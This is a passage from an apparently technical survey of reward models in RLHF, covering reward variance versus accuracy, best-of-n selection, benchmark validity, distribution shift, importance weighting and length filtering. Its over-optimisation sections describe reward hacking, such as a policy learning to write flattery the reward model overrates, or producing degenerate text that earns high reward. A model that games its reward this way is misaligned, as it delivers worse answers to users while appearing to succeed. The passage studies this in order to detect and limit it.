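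They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and UltraFeedback prompts. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback's responses. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between its scores, and put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models and both versions of ArmoRM.

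| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

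The compressed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM defined the goal. After one epoch, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The average of variance and accuracy predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.94.

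The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it rests on a handful of reward functions, and the experiment deliberately included a perfectly accurate one with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares. Longer training also favoured accuracy, because true quality levelled off sooner with the trained reward models than with the perfectly accurate one, and sometimes fell.

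High reward variance doesn't guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the scores it assigned rose the most during training. Because it was inaccurate, true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model also differed between policies, which a leaderboard with a single ranking can't show. This happens because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

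### Best-of-n selection

Accuracy is a better guide when nobody trains the policy. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so no reward model can do better than a perfectly accurate one.

A simple model shows how the benefit grows with accuracy. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use these assumptions to relate accuracy to the loss from an imperfect reward model. For best-of-n, the share of the possible improvement that the reward model achieves works out as

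$$\text{share} = \sin\bigl(\pi\,(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not the policy. An accuracy of 70 per cent gives 59 per cent of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. An accuracy of 80 per cent gives 81, and 90 per cent gives 95. In this model, higher accuracy always helps and choosing from more responses never does harm.

Most evidence suggests that more accurate reward models select better responses in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, which covered maths, code, factual questions and following instructions. They then used each of 113 reward models to select one response per prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they selected. Scores on the benchmark's maths section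 predicted maths and coding results especially well.

Wen and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning (PPO). They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They used each model in turn to define true quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs that the substitute ordered the same way as the model that defined quality. For each combination, they measured what share of the possible improvement in true quality they achieved by optimising for the substitute. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share, which would be 1 if both put the combinations in the same order, was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained with similarly accurate reward models could still turn out quite differently.

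Best-of-n is more predictable partly because it stays close to the original language model. Its KL divergence from that model is about

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 responses and still only 5.9 for 1,000. Every response it returns is one that the original model wrote. A policy in reinforcement learning updates thousands of times in response to the scores and can end up writing text that the original model would almost never have produced.

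### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. A reward model with excellent validation accuracy can cause it. Suppose the SFT model answers with a page of flattery once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores the flattery 6 points above an ordinary answer. If the validation responses come from the SFT model, about one pair in 5,000 contains flattery, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. Best-of-n with 16 responses picks the flattery for about one prompt in 600. But with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{12}$, or about 163,000, and writes it 94 per cent of the time.

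Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement, trained others on its labels, and measured its score as they optimised for the others. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the change in true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

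In the formula for best-of-n, true quality peaks at distance $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Validation accuracy is one number measured at a fixed point, so it can't show where the peak lies.

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy could at least predict how severe over-optimisation would be. They first defined true quality using a reward model trained on unflipped labels, and quality hardly fell as best-of-n chose from more responses. When they instead used a reward model trained with 15 per cent of its labels flipped, quality eventually fell for nearly all the substitutes, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. The independent noise in the simple model above can't produce such a fall, so some of the errors must have been systematic, with the highest scores going to worse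 responses.

### What the benchmarks predict

Most developers compare reward models on public benchmarks rather than on their own validation pairs. RewardBench has one pair per prompt and takes most of its prompts from earlier tests. RMB (Zhou et al., 2024) uses prompts from real users and includes sets of more than two responses. Its labels record agreement with people or language-model judges rather than objective correctness. Zhou et al. checked RMB scores against best-of-n results.

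Malik and colleagues took about 70 per cent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unpublished conversations with real users, so that developers couldn't already have tuned their models on them. The benchmark has six parts, which count equally in the final score. The three largest cover staying on topic (495 prompts), factual accuracy (475) and safety (450). The others cover maths, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u") and questions with several correct answers. Leading models score 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which leaves more room for their scores to differ.

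| Benchmark | Evidence on best-of-n | Evidence on trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | rank correlation of 0.75 in Wen and colleagues' simulation, with relabelled pairs | 0.61 in the same simulation with PPO; negative among nine leading reward models |
| RMB | compared by its authors | none here |
| RewardBench 2 | correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models | separates poor reward models from good ones, but not good ones from each other (17 reward models) |

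The negative result for RewardBench comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They scored the responses with nine leading reward models, used each reward model's scores to form preference pairs, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models and three unmodified ones.

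The best copy scored 1216 on the Arena's Elo-like scale, compared with 1178 for the original Llama and 1228 for a 70-billion-parameter version. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error. One of those four was trained using Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the *HelpSteer2* model that had once led RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues nonetheless give the strongest evidence that accuracy matters. Of the dozen measures they compared, plain accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes best predicted the Arena results, with a correlation of about 0.77. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall had almost no predictive value. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any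 one area.

With nine reward models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to exaggerate the correlation. The accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website. The result is therefore evidence that accuracy predicts policy quality when it is measured on data very similar to the intended use. It is weaker evidence about PPO, because DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of responses and the policy could not find new ones that the reward model overrated.

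Malik and colleagues did use PPO, with 17 reward models and Tulu 3 8B SFT as the initial policy. The initial policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and the comparable DPO model scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model, provided that they matched the policy. A reward model could lead to a much worse policy if it had a different starting model, as described earlier, or was trained on different kinds of prompt. Lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap for reward models with a different starting model. Other benchmarks also tracked best-of-n performance well and RLHF performance poorly. Malik and colleagues reported each run's best checkpoint, so their results leave out any later decline from over-optimisation.

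The difference between 0.87 and these weaker results may come partly from the choice of reward models. The 113 models in the best-of-n experiment ranged from poor to excellent, and outcomes are easier to predict over a wide range than among nine models that are all near the top.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

A stronger claim is that extra accuracy can make the policy worse. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. They used PPO with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at different points in training. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance, 64 to 77 for factuality and 44 to 70 for completeness. For all three qualities, moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most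 accurate ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting, but their experiments don't establish this. The separate reward models that graded the finished policies had accuracies of only 69.6, 77.8 and 70.9 per cent, barely better than the best reward models used in training, so grading mistakes could have lowered a policy's score. Accuracy also changed along with training time, which may have affected the scores in other ways. For relevance, the reward model behind the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, which is consistent with the work on reward variance, but for factuality it gave less varied scores. The study shows that choosing a reward model by accuracy alone didn't lead to the best policy in this setting, but not that higher accuracy made the policy worse.

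*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) offers a clearer mechanism by which a reward model's error can help training. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1, and the initial policy writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one. Training first moves almost all the probability to the mediocre response, then stalls because the policy rarely writes anything better for the reward to reinforce. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best response is rare enough.

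Other mistakes make little difference. If a bad response scores below the policy's current average, training usually makes it less likely even when the exact score is wrong. Wrong scores for very rare responses also have little effect over a limited training time, so a short run might never discover the flattery in the earlier example. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy. With $\bar r(x)$ as the average score of the initial policy's responses to the prompt, it counts a pair as correct when

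$$r(x, y^{\text{rejected}}) < \max\bigl\{\, r(x, y^{\text{chosen}}),\; \bar r(x) \,\bigr\}$$

If the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 0.2, the rejected response 0.5, and the policy's responses 1.1 on average, the pair counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure.

Shang and colleagues trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, running each combination three times. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak results. Their main experiments used ArmoRM to define true quality, but they saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

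Other recent work also finds that a reward model's benchmark score isn't enough to predict how good the trained policy will be. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks. It used each judge as the reward to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Both judges were generative, so the result may not apply directly to scoring models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores generally reflected the quality of its reward models, but that a higher score didn't always lead to a better policy. Its 72-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than its 7-billion-parameter one, which was more prone to rewarding longer answers.

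Benchmark accuracy doesn't always predict best-of-n results well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, and the two benchmarks it was compared with did worse. RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.87 came from tests that mostly had objectively correct answers.

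### What to measure beside accuracy

A developer who has already chosen a policy can learn more by sampling several of its responses to each training prompt. Scoring these responses with each candidate reward model gives the reward variance with little effort, once all the candidates are on a common scale. Labeling some of the responses then gives each reward model's accuracy on the text it will have to score at the start of training. The results of Razin and colleagues suggest considering variance and accuracy together and rejecting a reward model that does badly on either.

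How well accuracy predicts policy results also depends on which response pairs are used to measure it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy predicted PPO results best when the chosen responses came from near the top of the quality ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.64 to 0.67. This advantage largely disappeared when the number of human comparisons stayed fixed, so it isn't worth much extra labelling. Calibration error barely predicted results, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

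Tasks with checkable answers allow a direct test for over-optimisation. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of several thousand such prompts and plotted how often the response the reward model scored highest was correct as the number of responses to choose from increased. The curve should keep rising, but on a set of programming problems it fell for many reward models, because a larger set was more likely to include an incorrect program that the model scored too highly. These curves predicted the DPO results less well than accuracy on human votes did, but Frick and colleagues suggest they may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

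None of these measures replaces a short reinforcement learning run with the actual policy, reward model and prompts. The developer can save checkpoints during the run and have people, or a judge unrelated to the reward model, compare each checkpoint's responses with the initial policy's. Plotting the results of these comparisons and the reward model's score against KL divergence from the initial policy shows where the two begin to separate, and the developer can stop training there.

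## Matching the training data to the responses that will be scored

A reward model learns from one collection of responses and then scores another, which comes from a policy that keeps changing. Distribution match is how closely the prompts and responses in a dataset resemble those the reward model will have to score in use. To make this exact, treat each preference pair as three random draws: a prompt $x$, two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$ to that prompt, and a label $z$ from an annotator. The probability of the result is

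$$p(x, y_A, y_B, z) = p(x)\; p(y_A, y_B \mid x)\; p(z \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

The texts match perfectly if $p(x)$ and $p(y_A, y_B \mid x)$ are the same in training and in use. People's preferences, which the last factor describes, can still differ.

### What filtering can repair

If, for example, half of the training pairs are about programming but only a tenth of users' requests are, a developer can remove programming pairs until the proportions match. But if users ask for legal advice and the data has no legal prompts, filtering can't add them.

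Training responses can differ from the responses being scored even when the prompts are identical. UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models, and a reward model trained on them may have to score responses from a different model. Filtering can keep the pairs that most resemble that model's writing, if the dataset has enough of them.

Two groups can prefer different responses to the same prompt. For example, when someone asks about the dose of a medicine, one response might give only the number and another might add a page of warnings. Patients might prefer the short response, and a hospital the long one. Filtering the preference data helps the hospital only if it can tell from the data which annotators share its standard. Otherwise, the hospital needs new labels.

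### Measuring the mismatch

Total variation distance compares two histograms. If category $i$ makes up a share $P_i$ of the training data and $Q_i$ of the text in use, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

It is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no category in common. Here is an invented example:

| Kind of request | Training data | Use | Reward model's accuracy |
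|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| Code | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| Maths | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, so the distance is 0.30, meaning that 30 per cent of the training data would have to change category to match the text in use. Accuracy is 70.5 per cent on the training mix and 66.5 per cent on the mix in use. If accuracy within each category stays the same, overall accuracy can't change by more than the distance, which is 30 points here.

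Accuracy by subgroup is a practical check because a developer can use it to recalculate the average for any expected mix of requests. However, the distance between two datasets depends on the choice of categories. Two datasets could have the same mix of topics even though one contains GPT-4's answers and the other contains a much weaker model's.

The developer can also compare the datasets without using categories, by combining equal numbers of texts from each and training a classifier to predict which dataset each text came from. An accuracy of 50 per cent on new texts means the classifier has found no difference. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV now covers every difference between the texts, so a true accuracy of 65 per cent shows that the distance is at least 0.30. The classifier may reach a high accuracy by relying on a harmless difference,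 such as a blank line at the end of every text in one dataset. Subgroup accuracy measures the harm more directly, but it requires preference labels for responses like those the reward model will score.

### Which models wrote the TL;DR pairs

Two parts of one dataset can be very different. In the TL;DR comparisons, each summary is labeled with its source, and Huang and colleagues count 47 combinations of sources in the training set and 241 in the validation set.

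| Sources of the two summaries | Training pairs | Validation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference and second SFT model | 18,065 | 543 |
| Human reference and first SFT model | 7,947 | 0 |
| First SFT model for both | 7,653 | 0 |
| Human reference and fourth SFT model | 1,667 | 3,252 |
| Two 6-billion-parameter PPO policies with different reward models | 0 | 2,669 |
| Human reference and a 12-billion-parameter pretrained model | 0 | 1,682 |

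Pairs that contain only human references and summaries from the first two SFT models make up 54 per cent of the training set but only about 1 per cent of the validation set. The total variation distance between the two distributions of source combinations is therefore more than 0.5. More than 10,000 validation pairs contain a summary from a model that had only been pretrained, but no training pair does.

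Huang and colleagues consider the validation set a good test of generalisation for this reason, and they attribute the reward models' lower accuracy on it to the unfamiliar sources. Accuracy also varied widely across the 16 numbered batches of validation data, from 63.4 to 77.1 per cent for the largest model. The smallest model's accuracy was 50.8 per cent on one batch, about the same as guessing, and 77.1 per cent on another. Labellers may also have disagreed more in some batches, so the source models aren't the only possible explanation.

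### Importance weighting

Instead of removing pairs, a developer can give them different weights in the loss. If $P$ is the distribution of the training data and $Q$ the distribution in use, then for any loss $\ell$

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{Q}{P}\,\ell\right]$$

The ratio $Q/P$ is the importance weight, which in the example above is 0.5 for chat, 1.33 for code and 3 for maths. Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1, and it wastes more data. With 10,000 pairs, only 1,000 are about maths, so a filtered dataset with the right proportions can contain at most 3,333 pairs. Weighting keeps all 10,000 pairs, which are about as informative as 6,300 equally weighted pairs by a standard formula (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

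Weighting fails when a category has no training examples. Without any maths pairs, the weight for maths would be 0.3 divided by zero, and the weighted loss would leave maths out. The reward model's scores for maths would then depend on whatever it learned from chat and code pairs that carried over. Having very few examples is also a problem, because a handful of pairs with huge weights, and perhaps wrong labels, can dominate the training.

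The weights come from known proportions here, but developers can also learn them from a small target set, as a later section explains.

### Why the match worsens during policy training

Even if the training data perfectly matches the policy's responses at the start of reinforcement learning, the match doesn't last, because training changes the responses. Suppose the SFT model writes 2 per cent of its responses as numbered lists, and the reward model scores lists 2 points above other responses. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by $e^4$, or about 55, and writes lists 53 per cent of the time.

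If the reward model is trained on 50,000 pairs of the SFT model's responses, only about 20 of them compare one list with another. Such comparisons make up 28 per cent of the pairs the trained policy would produce. Importance weighting would give each of the 20 pairs a weight of nearly 700, so the reward model's ability to tell good lists from bad would depend on about 20 labels.

The drift can also lead to over-optimisation. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter policies reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the SFT model and ran words together without spaces. They got higher rewards than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human references less than 20 per cent of the time.

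More data from the SFT model may not solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show mathematically why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that can't represent people's preferences exactly has to approximate them, and ordinary training finds the approximation that works best for the SFT model's responses. A different approximation would usually work better for the current policy's responses, and the difference between the two approximations can remain even with unlimited training pairs.

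Drift doesn't always make a reward inaccurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge as the reward and compared its scores with an answer key on all 25,600 responses in a run. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. But correctness is easier to check than preference, and the judge was not a Bradley-Terry model.

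### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 and called it iterated online RLHF. Their first online policy did better than the earlier one, but they also used about 20 per cent more preference data and better training settings.

They therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two reward models with the same settings and the same amount of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset, most of them between responses from early models. The other learned from about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 with responses chosen by best-of-n selection, and 15,000 with responses from online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. This shows that the source of the responses matters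 as well as the number of labels, although the mixture was also more varied than the original data.

The main drawback is the cost of having people label new pairs in every round. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, using a simulator's choices instead of people's. Updating the policy directly on the same kind of feedback, without a reward model, worked better than offline RLHF but not as well as this method. Earlier online algorithms collapsed after a number of batches, so fresh data alone doesn't guarantee stable training.

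Some methods try to avoid the cost of new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model using the policy's own responses, after removing those whose scores are ambiguous. The reward model's existing scores determine which responses count as good, so this method may reinforce the model's confident mistakes.

### Selecting old pairs that resemble the new policy

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tested whether filtering could replace new labels. Their policy, GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters), responded to the prompts of about 75,000 pairs from Anthropic's data. A second model turned each response into a vector that mainly captured its style. They selected up to 2,000 pairs whose responses had vectors close to the policy's, trained a reward model on them, and ran PPO. Then they repeated the selection with the new policy.

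The table gives win rates after the first and second rounds against policies whose reward models were trained on 2,000 random pairs or on 75,000 pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 1,000 comparisons each time.

| Responses that had to resemble the policy's | Against 2,000 random pairs | Against 75,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 54%, then 55% | 38%, then 41% |
| Chosen in half the pairs, rejected in the other half | 50%, then 53% | 36%, then 55% |
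| Rejected | 53%, then 57% | 37%, then 55% |
| Chosen | 56%, then 59% | 40%, then 41% |

The sampling margin is about 3 points either way, so most of the filtered sets did somewhat better than random sets of the same size. Every filtered set lost to the full dataset in the first round, but two of the four beat it in the second. It is unclear why those two improved so much when the other two barely changed, particularly since the best filter in one column is among the worst in the other. Between 51 and 71 per cent of the selected prompts were the same in both rounds, which confirms that the best-matching pairs changed with the policy. The experiment covered only two rounds with a small, old model, so it is weak evidence that filtering can replace new labels.

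### Reweighting old pairs as the policy changes

Ackermann and colleagues keep all the old pairs and change their weights. For a policy $\pi$, the weight of a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y^{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\;\pi(y^{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\;\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

The probabilities of the prompt and the label cancel because they are the same for both policies. The method therefore corrects only for changes in the responses. It also needs pairs from a model whose probabilities the developer can calculate. The ratio always exists, because a language model gives every possible response some probability. But a finite dataset lacks most of the responses that the SFT model would almost never write.

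In their experiments, an existing reward model replaced human judges. They trained a new reward model on 278,496 pairs of the SFT model's responses, ran PPO for 100,000 responses, then recalculated the weights, retrained the reward model and resumed PPO. In each new round, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. The table shows how often the existing reward model preferred the policy's responses to the reference responses.

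| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages results from three random seeds, and the other rows come from single runs. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with the win rate for summaries rising from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent.

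Much of the gain seems to come from the changed KL penalty. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard PPO had a win rate of 59.6 per cent, PPO with only the new penalty had 67.5, and the full method had 71.7. The new penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Because a few extreme weights would have made training unstable, Ackermann and colleagues had to flatten them all by raising each to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a trillion into 1.03. This made the weights almost equal, so it isn't clear how they could account for much of the remaining gain.

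The best evidence for importance weighting itself comes from a toy problem in which the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model was a very small network. Without weights, the true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the training data. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. Responses with many tokens are much harder to reweight because the ratios for each token multiply.

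### When the preferences change too

Fresh responses don't help if the labels reflect the wrong standard. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) tested reward models on datasets that weren't used to train them. The study is about weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from pairs labeled by a smaller one. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the original labels. The table gives the accuracy of these comparison models, all built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

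| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Some test sets are harder than others, so a fair comparison tests models on the same data. Although all three datasets are supposed to measure helpfulness, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was 11.6 points less accurate on Anthropic's pairs than the model trained on Anthropic's own data. On HelpSteer3's pairs, the model trained on Anthropic's data was less accurate than the one trained on HelpSteer3 by almost the same amount.

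Weak-to-strong training added a smaller problem, which was that a model's gains over its teacher did not always carry over to other data. A Llama model that learned HelpSteer3 preferences from a smaller model's labels scored 75.7 per cent on HelpSteer3 but 54.4 per cent on Anthropic's data, which is close to chance. It was still about 1.5 points more accurate than its teacher on both. One Qwen model was 0.3 points more accurate than its teacher on HelpSteer3 but 2.6 points less accurate on Anthropic's data.

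Le and colleagues propose penalizing the reward model when its hidden vectors move too far from those of the model it started from. This often improved accuracy on new datasets. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the weaker labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, averaged over the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. But even models trained on the original labels scored 5.2 points lower on a new dataset than models trained on that dataset, and better use of the weak labels can't remove that difference.

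The study can't show how much of the loss comes from preferences, because the prompts and responses changed as well. HelpSteer3's chosen responses average 389 tokens and Anthropic's 56, a difference the next section discusses. The labelling methods also differ, since only HelpSteer3, of the three datasets, uses graded judgements from several annotators. To separate the causes, researchers could have annotators from one project relabel pairs from another. The prompts and responses would then be the same, so any change in the labels beyond the usual disagreement would reflect different preferences or instructions.

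## Filtering conversations by length

Length is one of the easiest properties to filter on because a program can count tokens without understanding the text. Developers often set a length limit and drop every preference pair above it before they train a reward model. This saves memory and time, but it changes the mix of conversations the model learns from. If developers filter their validation data the same way, the filter also changes the accuracy they measure.

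### Why developers remove long pairs

Training on long conversations takes a lot of memory and computing time. The processor has to keep intermediate results for every token until it has computed the gradient, so memory use rises with length. Computing time rises faster, because each attention layer compares every token with all the earlier ones. A 4,000-token conversation needs about 8 million comparisons per layer, 64 times as many as a 500-token one.

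Padding can add to the computation required. If a batch holds 63 texts of 300 tokens and one of 4,000, a program that pads them all to 4,000 tokens processes 256,000 positions, 91 per cent of which are padding.

A few long pairs can take up much of the compute used for training. If short, medium and long conversations make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a dataset and average 200, 600 and 2,000 tokens, the long ones contain 40 per cent of the tokens. A developer who removes them loses a tenth of the pairs and can use the freed compute to train on a larger number of short ones.

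However, memory limits rarely make it impossible to train on long conversations. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on texts of up to 131,072 tokens. They split each text across eight A100 GPUs and trained each model in at most 36 hours.

The backbone's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, sets a firmer limit. One of the judges, Con-J-Qwen2-7B, had a window of about 32,000 tokens. Tang and colleagues tried to extend it to 128,000 in two standard ways, by rescaling how the model represents token positions and by fine-tuning it on long texts. Both improved its judgements of long texts somewhat but made it much worse on RewardBench, where the texts are short. Their own method mixed long examples with ordinary preference data and left the RewardBench score almost unchanged, at 84.3 compared with 84.4.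 It lowered the score of another judge, Qwen3-8B, from 81.5 to 78.1.

Developers may also have no use for pairs with long responses. If the policy has to stop after 512 tokens, the reward model will never score a 2,000-token response from it. This doesn't justify removing pairs with long prompts, since users can still send those.

### Removal and truncation

Instead of removing a long pair, a developer can truncate it by cutting off the text beyond a maximum length. This keeps more data but can remove the text that the label was based on. Suppose the maximum is 2,048 tokens and a prompt of 1,900 tokens has two responses of 400 tokens each. Cutting off the end leaves the first 148 tokens of each response. If people rejected one response for its wrong conclusion, the remaining text may show no sign of the mistake.

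If the prompt has 2,100 tokens, nothing remains of either response and the two texts are identical. The reward model gives them the same score, so the loss is 0.693 whatever its parameters are, and the pair contributes no gradient. In a validation set, the pair counts as a tie.

Truncation also removes the end-of-text token, where the program reads the score. The program can add the token back after the cut, but this marks a response that may end mid-sentence as complete. A reward model trained on many such endings may stop penalizing them.

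Cutting from the start of the conversation keeps the responses whole but loses the earliest messages. If the user mentioned a peanut allergy in the first message and the rejected recipe contains peanuts, the reward model's input no longer includes the reason that recipe is worse.

Removing long conversations changes which prompts and responses appear in the data, but every remaining label still applies to the text the annotator saw. Truncating them keeps the range of topics but leaves some labels that nobody could predict from the remaining text.

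### Limits in tokens and in turns

In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) trained a reward model on only the UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had fewer than 512 tokens, the chosen response had the higher grade, and neither response contained the word "confidence". These rules left 33,000 of nearly 64,000 pairs. Wang and Xiong don't report how many pairs each rule removed.

If both responses in a pair must meet a length limit, the limit can remove a larger share of pairs than the share of responses that are too long. For example, if 20 per cent of responses are too long and the lengths within a pair are unrelated, the limit removes 36 per cent of pairs. It removes fewer pairs if the two responses to a prompt tend to have similar lengths.

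During reinforcement learning, Wang and Xiong's policy could write responses of up to 1,024 tokens, twice the limit for the reward model's training data. The policy started from a model fine-tuned on preferred responses from the filtered data, so most of its first responses were probably within that limit. But as training continued, it could shift to responses longer than any the reward model had been trained on.

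Other developers limit the number of turns. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations between users and ChatGPT, and excluded those with more than ten turns "to maintain task focus and coherence". The paper trained a policy directly on the resulting pairs rather than a reward model, but the filter would work the same way for either. Turn limits and token limits can remove different conversations. Ten turns of small talk may contain 500 tokens, while a single question about a pasted contract may contain 20,000.

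Turn limits also disproportionately remove messages in which users give feedback on an answer. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify user messages and found that requests to try again with some feedback on the previous answer made up 27 per cent of all messages but 83 per cent of those after the fifth turn. A five-turn limit would remove all of that late feedback. A ten-turn limit probably removes few conversations, because WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns.

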